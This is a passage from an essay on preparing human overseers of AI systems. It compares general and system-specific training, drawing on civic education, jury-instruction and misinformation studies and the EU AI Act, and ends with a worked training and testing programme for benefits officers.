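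Recchia and colleagues tried to teach the methods of good judges to an AI by training GPT-4o, a later model, on 72 records of how the two best researchers in the unassisted group had worked. Using these methods, it answered no better than when asked directly. They didn't try teaching the same methods to people. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some new judges to practise with feedback on questions with known answers, then compare them with untrained judges on a subject that neither group had studied.

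## What the education of citizens, jurors and officials can teach

Democracies already ask people to judge subjects they have never studied. Voters choose between rival plans for hospitals and railways, and jurors decide whether a company's accounts were fraudulent. Hardly any of them have practised on the question in front of them. Supporters of general training can turn this into an argument:

1. Voters, jurors and senior officials have to judge questions that nobody could have listed when they were at school, and they often have to hold specialists to account.
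2. Democracies prepare them through broad education and experience of public life, not by drilling them on particular questions.
3. This preparation works reasonably well.
4. Overseers of AI also face unforeseen questions, and also check work that they could not always do themselves.
5. Organisations should therefore prepare overseers in the same way.

The argument has distinguished supporters, but it depends on how similar the jobs are and on whether broad education makes people better judges.

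### The case for broad education

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill defended general education in an address to students at St Andrews in 1867. He said that people are human beings before they are lawyers or doctors, and that if education makes them capable and sensible, they will make themselves capable and sensible lawyers or doctors. He had argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people also learn by taking part in public life. Jurors and parish officers have to weigh interests other than their own, and they work alongside people with more experience of public business.

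The job Mill gave parliament is even closer to the overseer's. He thought a large elected assembly was unfit to run a country's administration, or even to draft its laws, and should leave both to trained people. Its job was to watch those people, make them explain what they had done, and dismiss them if they abused their trust. If he was right, people can control specialists without being able to do the specialists' work.

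In *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that a society that keeps changing must teach its members initiative and adaptability, or the changes will overwhelm them. This reasoning suits fast-changing technology.

Neither Mill nor Dewey was recommending a course in thinking by itself, though. Mill told the same students that there should also be schools of law, medicine and engineering. Dewey rejected the theory that schools can strengthen general powers, such as observation and memory, by exercising them on any material. He thought people could not develop such a power separately from the things they used it on. He would probably have agreed with McPeck that a course in thinking needs a subject.

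Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the early 1830s, described the jury as a free school that was always open, where jurors learned about the law from judges and lawyers and got used to taking responsibility for something besides their own affairs. He was sure that juries were good for the jurors, but he didn't know whether they were good for the people whose cases they decided. Similarly, a novice whom a hospital puts in charge of an AI system may learn from the work while her mistakes harm patients.

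In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the ideal of a citizen competent in all public affairs, writing that he had never met anyone, president or professor, who came close to it. He argued that schools could not solve this because public problems change faster than teachers can learn about them. He wanted the public to leave most questions to insiders and to step in only when the insiders' disagreements became a crisis. Even then, he thought people should look for simple outward signs, such as which side was willing to let others examine its claims, rather than try to judge the substance.

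Dewey accepted much of this, but replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. The public therefore needs only the ability to judge how experts' knowledge bears on its own concerns, not the knowledge itself. This is a good reason to consult the people an AI system affects. The argument is less useful for software that reads head scans, because patients can't feel which of its outputs are wrong.

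### Citizens, jurors and officials

Citizens judge many matters over a lifetime, mostly by choosing who will govern. Many of their decisions are about goals, such as whether a town should build a library or cut its taxes. Two well-informed people can disagree about that without either being mistaken.

Jurors decide one case, usually with no training, but the court does a lot to prepare them. Lawyers for each side present evidence and attack the other side's, and the judge explains what the law requires. The jurors then discuss the case as a group. A juror doesn't have to think of every weak point in a witness's story, because the opposing lawyer's job is to point them out.

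Senior officials judge specialists' advice every day. In 1854, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan reported that patronage was filling British government offices with too many idle and incapable people. They proposed recruiting able young people through competitive examinations in subjects such as classics, mathematics and history. The recruits would learn the work of government after they joined. The resulting system produced generalist administrators who might move from pensions to defence and have to handle both.

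In 1968 a committee under Lord Fulton complained that the British civil service still admired the gifted amateur, that administrators changed jobs too often to master any field, and that scientists and engineers had too little authority. It wanted administrators to specialise in either economic or social policy, and proposed a college to train them.

Both reports could be right, because Northcote and Trevelyan compared generalists with people who owed their jobs to patronage, whereas Fulton compared them with people who knew the subject. But neither report measured whether generalists or specialists made better decisions.

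The reform of 1854 is also better evidence for selecting able people than for educating them broadly. An examination in Greek identifies people who learn quickly and work hard, whether or not Greek has improved their judgement. An employer could follow the reform's example by choosing able overseers and then training them on the specific AI system.

### How well the analogy holds

The table compares the three roles with the overseer's on five points that affect what kind of preparation makes sense.

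| | Citizens | Jurors | Generalist officials | Overseers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can teachers foresee the questions? | Hardly ever | The kind of question, but not the case | Some of them, until the official changes jobs | Often many of them, until the system changes |
| Do people find out about their mistakes? | Rarely | Very rarely | Sometimes, often late | Rarely, unless someone arranges it |
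| Who decides? | Everyone who votes | A group, after discussion | One person in a hierarchy | Usually one person |
| Are they independent of those they judge? | Mostly | Yes, by law | Partly | Often not |
| What is the role mainly for? | Legitimacy | Legitimacy and accuracy | Competent administration | Mostly accuracy |

The analogy is strongest for questions that nobody can foresee. Someone who leaves school at 18 may vote for another 60 years, so her teachers can't tell her which issues she will vote on. A hospital that uses AI to detect bleeds can list many of the errors its radiologists will see next month. An overseer who reviews a different AI agent every few weeks is more like an official who has just moved from pensions to defence, so she has more to gain from broad preparation than the radiologists do.

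The analogy with voters and jurors is misleading when it comes to practice with feedback. Democracies don't give voters such practice partly because they can't. It requires questions with known answers, and nobody can show a voter how the country would have fared under the party she rejected. Jurors seldom learn whether their verdict was right. A hospital can compare its software's outputs with confirmed diagnoses and let radiologists practise on the results, so the fact that democracies manage without such practice is no reason for a hospital to do the same.

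Other people also limit the harm from a voter's or juror's mistake. One voter's mistake almost never changes an election, and other jurors may talk a confused colleague out of hers. A radiologist who oversees an AI's scan readings alone has no such protection, so a hospital needs better judgement from each radiologist than a democracy needs from each voter.

Overseers are also often less independent than jurors and voters. Courts exclude jurors who have a stake in the case, and voters can dismiss a government without its permission. An overseer may work for the company that bought the AI system to save money, and her manager may not welcome frequent objections. She also doesn't usually hear from anyone whose job is to argue that an output is wrong. Neither general nor specific education can provide that opponent, but debate between AI systems, the method that Irving and Askell considered,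 is an attempt to do so.

### Who should decide, and who will decide well

The most important difference between voters and people who oversee AI is legitimacy. People are entitled to vote because the decisions affect their lives, even if they aren't the most likely to find the best policy. Some political theorists believe that voters also decide well, but that claim needs its own evidence. Mill distinguished the right to vote from the ability to judge well. He thought nearly every adult should have a vote, women included, but he proposed extra votes for educated people because he didn't think everyone's judgement was equally good.

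Juries are also valued for more than their accuracy. A defendant could reasonably prefer a verdict from 12 fellow citizens to one from a government employee, even if the employee would be right slightly more often. Few patients would make the same trade and have a representative panel of citizens read their head scan, because they want any bleed to be found.

Some oversight requires both legitimacy and accuracy. When an AI system helps decide which families a child-welfare worker should visit, someone has to weigh the harm of missing an abused child against the harm of investigating an innocent family. Citizens have a claim to be heard on that tradeoff, whatever they know about AI. In signal detection terms, they can help choose how readily overseers should object, but overseers also need the skill to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which a vote can't give them.

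So even a sound argument for democracy can't show that broad education prepares people to catch errors. But researchers have tested several kinds of training for citizens and jurors, and their results are more useful for designing a course for overseers.

### Teaching students to check a source

Judging whether a website is trustworthy is a fairly new task for citizens. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students do it. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American organisations for children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500, but its website also looks official.

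Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for an accurate description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion. On the College's site, every fact checker scored 2, the historians averaged 0.7 and the 25 students averaged 0.16. Most of the students thought the College was the more reliable organisation.

The fact checkers did better because they left the page almost immediately. One spent eight seconds on the College's site, then searched for the group's name and read about its origins elsewhere before returning to the article. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and were often misled by its logo or web address.

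The historians' scores weaken the case for general training. Wineburg and McGrew recruited historians because they habitually ask who wrote a document and why, a habit that critical thinking courses try to teach. This habit didn't reliably keep them from being misled by an unfamiliar website. The fact checkers had a more specific routine, but they could use it on pages about bullying and the minimum wage alike. They also did this kind of work for a living. Each professional group had only ten people, so the exact scores may not be typical.

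Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether teachers could teach the routine to students. Over three months, 271 high-school students had six one-hour lessons as part of a compulsory course on government, while 228 others took the course without the lessons. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, report that college students also learned to evaluate internet sources in a self-paced online course.

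A sample lesson in the supplement to the high-school study shows how to teach students to check sources without teaching them to distrust everything. The teacher first shows the Against Malaria Foundation's website and judges it only by what is on the page. Its plain design, ".com" address and prominent requests for money might make students suspicious. Students then search elsewhere and find that the foundation is a well-respected charity.

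The teacher then shows a post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers and a popular health website. This time the students discover that American regulators have repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products. Students who had learned only to be suspicious would misjudge the charity, and those who trusted qualifications would misjudge the doctor. A course for overseers could likewise pair a correct output that looks odd with a wrong one that looks convincing.

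The researchers had first piloted the lessons with 441 students. These students improved too, but Wineburg and colleagues concluded that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and rewrote the lessons to spend more time on lateral reading. This is some support for depth over breadth, though they based their conclusion on students' answers and discussions with teachers, not on an experiment comparing the two versions.

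The test in the main study was less balanced than the sample lesson. At least four of its tasks had a source that deserved doubt, such as a climate website funded by fossil-fuel companies, so students could have gained some marks just by becoming warier. Wariness would not have helped with two other tasks, in which students had to choose the more trustworthy of two sources. In one, the better source was a Wikipedia entry and the worse was a page with a university address. The transfer was also near, because the websites were new but the questions were the same before and after the lessons.

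Overseers can use lateral reading for some outputs, such as a reference in a chatbot's answer. But lateral reading works mainly by finding out who is behind a page, and an overseer who knows which language model wrote an answer still knows little about whether it is true, because the same model produces both true and false sentences. She has to check each claim, and outside sources can mislead her too, as they may have misled the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers. For a head scan, there is no other website to consult, although earlier scans and the patient's notes can sometimes serve the same purpose.

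### Do misinformation games teach judgement or distrust?

Bad News and Go Viral! are browser games that teach players to recognise techniques for spreading misinformation. Psychologists call this approach inoculation because, as with a vaccine, a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to help people resist stronger doses later. In early studies, people rated news items before and after playing, and researchers concluded that the games made them better at spotting fakes.

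Some of those studies could not show whether players had also begun to doubt true news. In two experiments on the game Bad News, each test contained 18 false headlines and three true ones, and the main analysis left out the true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers. They separately measured how well people told true news from fake and how readily they called any news false. The table shows how much each measure rose, in standard deviations, among people who played one of the games and in comparison groups that played Tetris or did nothing.

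| | Misinformation game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true news from fake | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to call news false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

On these figures, the games had much the same effect as the hypothetical suspicion course. But the evidence that they failed to improve judgement is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.38 for the difference of 0.08, so the games may have helped modestly.

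In one of the original studies covered by the reanalysis, players did become slightly better at telling true news from fake, but the true headlines were obviously reliable and the fake ones were more ambiguous. Players who had become warier of anything doubtful would rate the fake headlines lower and not change their ratings of the true ones, which would look like better judgement. A test of AI overseers could produce the same misleading result if the correct outputs are easy to judge and the planted errors are hard. Evaluators therefore need correct outputs that are as difficult to judge as the wrong ones.

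Later results conflict. Four teams repeated one of the Bad News experiments with more true tweets and found that the game reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell good information from bad. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis and quotes the researchers as saying that inoculation did not induce response bias.

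The larger analysis is better evidence that inoculation can improve judgement, and a small improvement would be consistent with Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's figures. It is harder to explain why one analysis found a clear rise in distrust and the other found none, though this may be partly because the larger one includes videos as well as games. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both the larger analysis and one of the papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had criticised. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in the games would be useful. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of the games, notes that researchers still disagree.

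A course designer can add practice with feedback without waiting for them to agree. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that adding exercises with feedback made the games better at teaching people to tell true from false. That is consistent with the traffic-light experiment, in which practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit. A warning alone seems to help less. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in both true and false headlines.

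### What jurors do with a warning

Judges sometimes warn jurors that eyewitnesses can be mistaken. After a 2011 case called Henderson, New Jersey's courts adopted long instructions explaining why witnesses may pick out the wrong person. The instructions cover the weaknesses of human memory and the danger that a police officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect will steer the witness towards it.

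In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested these instructions on volunteer jurors, who each watched a video of a trial with either strong or weak eyewitness evidence. According to the radio station KCUR (2016), the officer who showed the photographs knew which one was the suspect only in the weak version. The instructions made jurors much less likely to convict in both versions, whereas instructions that improved their judgement would have reduced convictions mainly in the weak one.

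An older American instruction, named after the Telfaire case, had an even clearer effect in another experiment. It reduced guilty verdicts from 41% to 7% when the eyewitness evidence was strong. When the evidence was weak, jurors who heard the instruction returned guilty verdicts only 3% of the time. They therefore treated strong and weak evidence almost alike, while jurors who hadn't heard it clearly distinguished the two.

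In *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017), 452 mock jurors watched one of 20 versions of a trial. The versions differed in how well the witness could have seen the crime, how well the police had conducted the identification, and what help jurors received. No form of the instructions changed the verdicts. Testimony from an expert on eyewitnesses made jurors less likely to convict, whether the evidence was good or bad.

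Even without the instructions or the expert, jurors convicted more often when the police had conducted the identification properly. But neither got them to take account of how well the witness could have seen the crime. With only about 23 people watching each version, the experiment could have missed small effects. Its results also differ from those of Papailiou and colleagues on whether the Henderson instructions make jurors more sceptical, though neither study found that the instructions make jurors more discerning.

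A list of possible problems may not help jurors much because they still have to decide how serious each problem is in their case. Shorter, more specific advice has had better results. A witness's confidence is more informative when she first identifies someone than when she testifies in court months later. In one experiment in *Keep it simple*, simple directions from an expert did more than an extract from the Henderson instructions to help potential jurors judge confidence according to when the witness had expressed it.

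*Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* mentions another success, a teaching aid that Pawlenko and colleagues tested in 2013. It made jurors more sensitive to bad police procedure. However, no study up to then had found a way to make them more sensitive to poor conditions for seeing the crime.

The more successful lessons for citizens and jurors tell them to check something they can observe, such as who runs a website or when a witness became confident. A hospital could similarly tell radiologists to look again at the membrane folds when the software finds nothing. A general reminder that the software can be wrong may only make them doubt everything it finds.

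### Building distrust into oversight

Democracies don't rely on education alone. They also expect people in power to be incompetent or self-interested at times, and arrange elections, courts and appeals accordingly. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can reasonably trust democratic institutions precisely because those institutions have distrust built into them. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies the idea to overseers of AI, who may lack the skill to do the job or have reasons not to do it properly. He proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies:

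- **Justification.** An organisation should show, preferably with tests, that its overseers can do what it expects of them.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions.** Groups should take some decisions, because one person may be biased or corrupt.
- **Limited competence.** No oversight body should have unchecked power.
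- **Justiciability and accountability.** People should be able to challenge decisions and hold overseers responsible for failures.
- **Transparency.** Organisations should publish how their oversight works and how well their overseers perform.

Laux judges that these principles improve overseers' incentives more than their skill. Rotation could even reduce skill, because auditors who keep moving have less time to learn about each system. Fulton made much the same complaint about administrators. Group decisions don't guarantee better judgement either, since members can reinforce each other's mistakes.

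The size of the group also matters. The draft of the AI Act that Laux analysed required at least two people to confirm identifications by certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. The second person can guard against dishonesty, but Laux argues that the law should require a third if the aim is better judgement, because two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their opinions.

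Laux's first and last principles would help people find out which kind of training works best, though he doesn't answer that question himself. He points out that the draft Act required overseers to be competent but didn't specify the qualifications they needed. If organisations had to test their overseers and publish the results, they could compare the different courses they had chosen, provided their tests were similar. He also warns that such tests are easier to design for safety than for fairness, because people have to agree on what a fair outcome is before they can count mistakes.

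### Teaching oversight in schools

Laux concentrates on institutions, whereas Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, describe oversight as a human capacity that combines AI literacy, ethical judgement and an awareness of people's needs. They propose teaching it at every level of education. Schoolchildren would learn how digital systems influence what people see and do, and practise questioning a source's credibility and motives. Students training for professions such as medicine and teaching would work through realistic scenarios, and adults would keep learning as technology changed.

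The proposal would reach people whom no employer will train. Most people encounter AI in social media feeds, or when a public body uses it to make decisions about them. They may notice that something is wrong and complain, though they aren't overseers in the usual sense, since nobody has assigned them to check anything. Training on a specific system, such as a hospital's course on its bleed detector, doesn't help them.

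Xie and Cullen also want people to examine what they ask of AI, because some human demands are harmful. This is a useful addition to the overseer's job, since an overseer who only compares outputs with instructions would approve an output that perfectly carries out a request nobody should have made.

Xie and Cullen's main argument for education is that good judgement remains useful from one generation of technology to the next, while laws and technical audits need constant revision as AI changes. This case for general training on a national scale depends on the same far transfer. They say that their paper is conceptual, with no empirical results, and that tools for measuring the capacity are still in development. They call their approach cost-effective but don't compare its cost with any alternative's.

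Evidence from civic training supports a smaller version of the plan. Six hours of lessons on checking sources improved students' judgement, and schools could add practice at judging AI answers, some right and some wrong. A pupil who later became a radiologist might then be quicker to check a convincing output, but her hospital would still have to teach her which bleeds its software tends to miss.

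## Building and maintaining a training programme

A hospital that wants its radiologists to know which bleeds the software misses has to decide what to teach them, how many hours the training should take, and how to check whether they have learned it. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for such training, but it is low and most of it doesn't apply yet.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act lists five things the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do. The table shows the kind of preparation each one mainly needs.

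| Ability listed in Article 14(4) | Preparation it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | System-specific training, with some AI literacy for anomalies that nobody has listed |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | AI literacy or general reasoning training |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | System-specific training, with some probability |
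| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Subject expertise, and the authority to act on it |
| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | System-specific training |

Three of the five depend mainly on knowing the particular system. Awareness of automation bias is the only one an instructor could teach without mentioning any system. It is also the least demanding, because a person can be aware of the bias and still accept a wrong recommendation.

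Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is responsible for training those people. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in it. The article doesn't specify training hours, a syllabus or a test.

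Two other duties in Article 26 affect training. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, and those logs are a good source of real errors to practise on. Deployers must also suspend a system and report it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so overseers need to know whom to tell when they notice a pattern that suggests one.

The EU weakened a separate duty on AI literacy in July 2026. Article 4 of the Act had required every organisation that supplied or used AI to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, organisations need only take "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not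 suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms.

According to *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), a legal commentary on Mondaq, organisations should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. The German regulator's page *AI literacy*, written before the change, also advised organisations to document their training and update it as the technology developed. Handing out a manual is probably not enough. The European Commission's earlier view was that asking staff to read the instructions for use may often be ineffective, according to the law firm Travers Smith in *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*.

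The Omnibus also postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

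An inspector will find it easier to confirm that a course took place than that it worked. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal penalties attached to human oversight, calls such procedural evidence a poor proxy for effective oversight. An organisation could meet the letter of Article 26 with a course that teaches its overseers nothing useful.

### The rule on automation bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the part of Article 14 that concerns automation bias. They examine how the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers, and why its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but an inspector cannot tell whether an overseer had it in mind when she accepted the system's output.

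In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the focus on providers does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital, not the provider, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on the bias and make both providers and deployers accountable.

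The experiments with engineering students and jurors support their doubts, since warnings alone did little to help the students catch the spacecraft aid's first miss or to make the jurors more discerning. But the gap in the law is narrower than Article 14 alone suggests, because Article 26 still requires deployers to train overseers. Standards based on research would also rely on experiments that mostly tested students or online workers for an hour or less.

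### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives much more detailed advice on training than the Act does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report in its TechDispatch series, covers automated decisions with or without AI and does not claim to interpret the law. It recommends that training include at least:

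- how the system works, and what it can and can't do
- a sample of cases where it failed, with instructions for responding to the most common failures
- the actions that overseers have to perform, such as approving an output or explaining a rejection
- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control
- the purpose of the oversight, including whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm
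- criteria for a good decision, if the task has no clear right answer

Most of this is system-specific. The report also recommends that instructors adapt the course to trainees' levels of expertise, and suggests that overseers record their own decision before they see the system's, if they have time.

In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, exposing students to failures reduced automation bias, but only for the kind of failure they had experienced. The sample of failures used in training should therefore cover every kind of mistake the system is known to make.

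The advice about the purpose of oversight is easy to overlook. A bank overseer who stops a legitimate payment annoys a customer, but a patient can die if an overseer misses a breast cancer. Telling overseers which mistake is worse takes a few minutes and should change how readily they object. Most of the training hours are for improving their ability to tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs.

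### Designing the course

The designer should begin by listing the errors that matter. System logs, complaints, appeals, the provider's documentation and other users of the same product can supply examples. The list should rank errors by the harm they do, since a rare error may matter more than a common one, and include situations in which nobody should rely on the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the AI Act into questions for employers, includes one on whether overseers have guidance on recognising unsuitable input data or conditions.

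The next step is to decide which errors instructors can know in advance. A fair method is to list the types of error found in the first six months, then count how many of the next six months' errors fit the list. Sorting the whole year's errors afterwards is less fair, because every error can be given a type and then called predictable.

A training programme should start by selecting people who already know the subject, because a short course can't supply years of expertise. Before training, each candidate should do a sample of the underlying work without the AI. Her manager must also be willing to give her the authority to overrule the system.

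Trainees should spend most of their time practising on a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with feedback. The designer should leave some known types of error out of the lessons and save them for the three-part test described earlier.

A certificate should name the system, its version and the task, because passing on one version is weak evidence that someone can oversee the next. The organisation needs to decide in advance what happens to people who fail. If its staffing plan depends on everyone passing, the test can't screen anyone out. The programme's designer specifies which dates and events trigger a refresher.

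### Three questions for dividing the hours

Designers still have to divide a limited number of hours between general and system-specific training. Three questions can help, though they are a rule of thumb and not a tested formula:

1. What share of the serious errors can instructors list?
2. How long does the system stay unchanged?
3. Do overseers find out about their mistakes?

The longer the list and the more stable the system, the more training hours should go to that system. Finally, the course can be shorter if overseers quickly find out on the job when they were wrong. If they rarely do, they have to learn it from the course and from errors planted in their work afterwards.

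| | Benefits officer | Radiologist with a bleed detector | Engineer supervising coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that instructors can list | Most, if the rules are clear and the records good | Many | Some recurring ones, but tasks vary widely |
| Time without a change | Perhaps a year | Until an update or a new scanner | Perhaps weeks |
| Feedback on mistakes | Mainly wrongful refusals, when claimants appeal | Some, often months later | Fast if the code fails a check, slow if the defect is silent |

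A benefits officer checks an AI system that reads claims and recommends a payment or a refusal. The correct answer usually follows from published rules, so her agency can work it out for past cases and list the system's common mistakes. She should spend most of her training time on those mistakes. Appeals are lopsided feedback because people wrongly refused may appeal, while people overpaid seldom do. If appeals were her only feedback, she could learn to approve too many claims.

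The radiologist already has the subject expertise, so she needs only a short course. Most of it should cover her detector's typical misses and false alarms, with a little AI literacy in case a new scanner changes how the detector behaves. Practice on past scans with confirmed diagnoses can make up for the slow feedback she gets at work.

**The engineer** has the strongest case for broader training. A list of her agent's errors may be out of date before she has used the agent much, and her next task may produce errors that aren't on it. She will get more from learning how to design a test that could expose a silent defect, how to trace a fault back through an agent's steps, and when to stop the agent before it does something irreversible. Much of this is software expertise rather than general critical thinking. She still needs some hours with the particular agent, if only to learn how to interrupt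 it and what its permission settings allow.

### A 40-hour programme for benefits officers

Suppose a benefits agency has 30 officers and can spare 40 hours to train each one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The agency bases its list on errors from the first half of last year. It then reviews 1,000 recommendations from the second half and finds 40 serious errors, of which 28 (70%) fit the list. In 12 of these 28, the system treated irregular earnings as steady. In eight it counted someone who had moved out of the household, in five it misread a scanned document, and in three it applied a new rule from the wrong date. The 12 errors that don't fit the list have little in common.

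| Part of the programme | Hours |
|---|---|
| Benefit rules behind the listed errors, practised without the AI | 6 |
| Finding the four listed types of error | 16 |
| Finding errors of other types | 7 |
| AI literacy, automation bias and base rates | 3 |
| Overriding, reporting and stopping the system | 3 |
| Test and review | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Of the 23 hours spent on finding errors, 16 go to the listed types, because these account for about 70% of the serious errors. This split is only a starting point. If officers master the listed types in ten hours, the agency should move the other six to unfamiliar types.

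In a typical exercise, an officer receives the file of a cleaner who earned £900, £1,400 and £700 in the last three months. The officer works out the average, £1,000, and decides the claim. She then sees that the system used £1,400 as the monthly income, decides whether to object, and finds out whether she was right. The next file is similar, but the claimant has a new contract that pays £1,400 every month, so the system's figure is correct. An officer who has only learned to distrust the system on earnings will get the second file wrong.

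In the seven hours on other errors, the instructor mixes varied mistakes into ordinary files without announcing them. Officers practise tracing a recommendation back through the documents to find the incorrect entry.

The test takes four hours and consists of 120 short files, at two minutes each. The system is right on 80 of them. It is wrong on 40, half of them listed types and half types that the course left out. To pass, an officer has to

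- catch at least 14 of the 20 listed errors,
- catch at least 8 of the 20 unfamiliar ones, and
- object to no more than 12 of the 80 right recommendations.

An officer who objects to everything will fail because of the limit on false alarms. The test of a changed system has to wait until the supplier provides the next version.

Suppose that untrained officers catch 50% of errors of the listed types and 40% of other errors, while officers trained as well as the agency hopes catch 80% and 50%. Both groups object to 10% of correct recommendations. If the files are independent, a well-trained officer has about a 75% chance of passing and an untrained one about 3%. A quarter of well-trained officers would therefore fail through bad luck, so the agency should let officers who fail retake the test with new files. With two attempts, the chance of passing rises to 94% for well-trained officers and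 6% for untrained ones.

The 20 unfamiliar errors are too few to show whether an individual officer has learned anything about new kinds of error, because an untrained officer would pass that part 58% of the time. To find out whether the course teaches this, the agency has to compare the average score of all 30 officers with that of a group that hasn't yet taken it.

At these rates, officers would catch about 28 of the 40 serious errors in every 1,000 recommendations, up from about 19. That is probably optimistic, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and only 4% of recommendations at work are wrong, compared with a third in the test.

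### The cost of a changing system

Suppose the core of a system-specific course is an eight-hour module that overseers repeat each time the system changes. This takes each overseer eight hours a year if the system changes annually, but about 59 hours if it changes every seven weeks, because they repeat the module about 7.4 times a year. That is longer than the benefits officers' whole course. In a working year of 1,700 hours, the module's share of an overseer's time rises from 0.5% to 3.5%, and for a team of 50 engineers it would take nearly 3,000 hours a year.

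Organisations can reduce training time by teaching the full module once a year and giving a one-hour briefing on the differences after every other update, which takes about 14 hours a year. This works only if somebody has tested the new version and knows what changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks whether the provider and deployer have a continuing way to exchange such information as new risks emerge. Organisations can also install updates less often, but they then keep the old version's errors for longer and may go without security fixes.

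A short test can show who needs to repeat the module. If everyone takes a half-hour test on each new version, and half pass and skip the module, average training time falls from 59 hours to about 33. The pass rate also shows how well the old training carried over. If nearly everyone passes, the agency can keep the specific training. If nearly everyone fails every seven weeks, the lessons are going out of date too fast to justify the time, and some of the hours should move to subject expertise, fault tracing and checks that don't depend on the version.

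### Keeping overseers ready

Overseers need to do some of the underlying work without the AI, because otherwise they may lose the skill or never fully acquire it. If each benefits officer decides claims unaided for two hours a month, that comes to 24 hours a year. The claims need decisions anyway, so if the AI would have halved the time, the practice adds 12 hours a year per officer.

The TechDispatch report cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as a warning. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. The report attributes the pilots' response partly to their reliance on automated systems they did not understand well enough. By that account, they lacked both manual practice and knowledge of the specific system, so refresher training in only one of these might not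 have saved them.

Planted errors keep officers in practice at the rest of the job. If each benefits officer handles about 100 recommendations a week and the agency plants one error among them, the 30 officers together see 390 planted errors in a quarter, enough to estimate the share they catch as a group to within about five percentage points. A single officer sees only 13, so her own rate is unreliable until she has a year's worth of results. The agency should tell officers that it plants errors, without saying when, and must intercept each one before it affects a claimant.

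The TechDispatch report recommends the airport method, Threat Image Projection, partly because screeners learn at once what they found or missed. They get feedback only on planted items, so the method should also avoid the reluctance to report rare targets that Caruso and colleagues found when people got feedback on everything. For overseers who watch a system continuously, the report suggests short "awareness checkpoints", such as a question about the current situation or a simulated anomaly.

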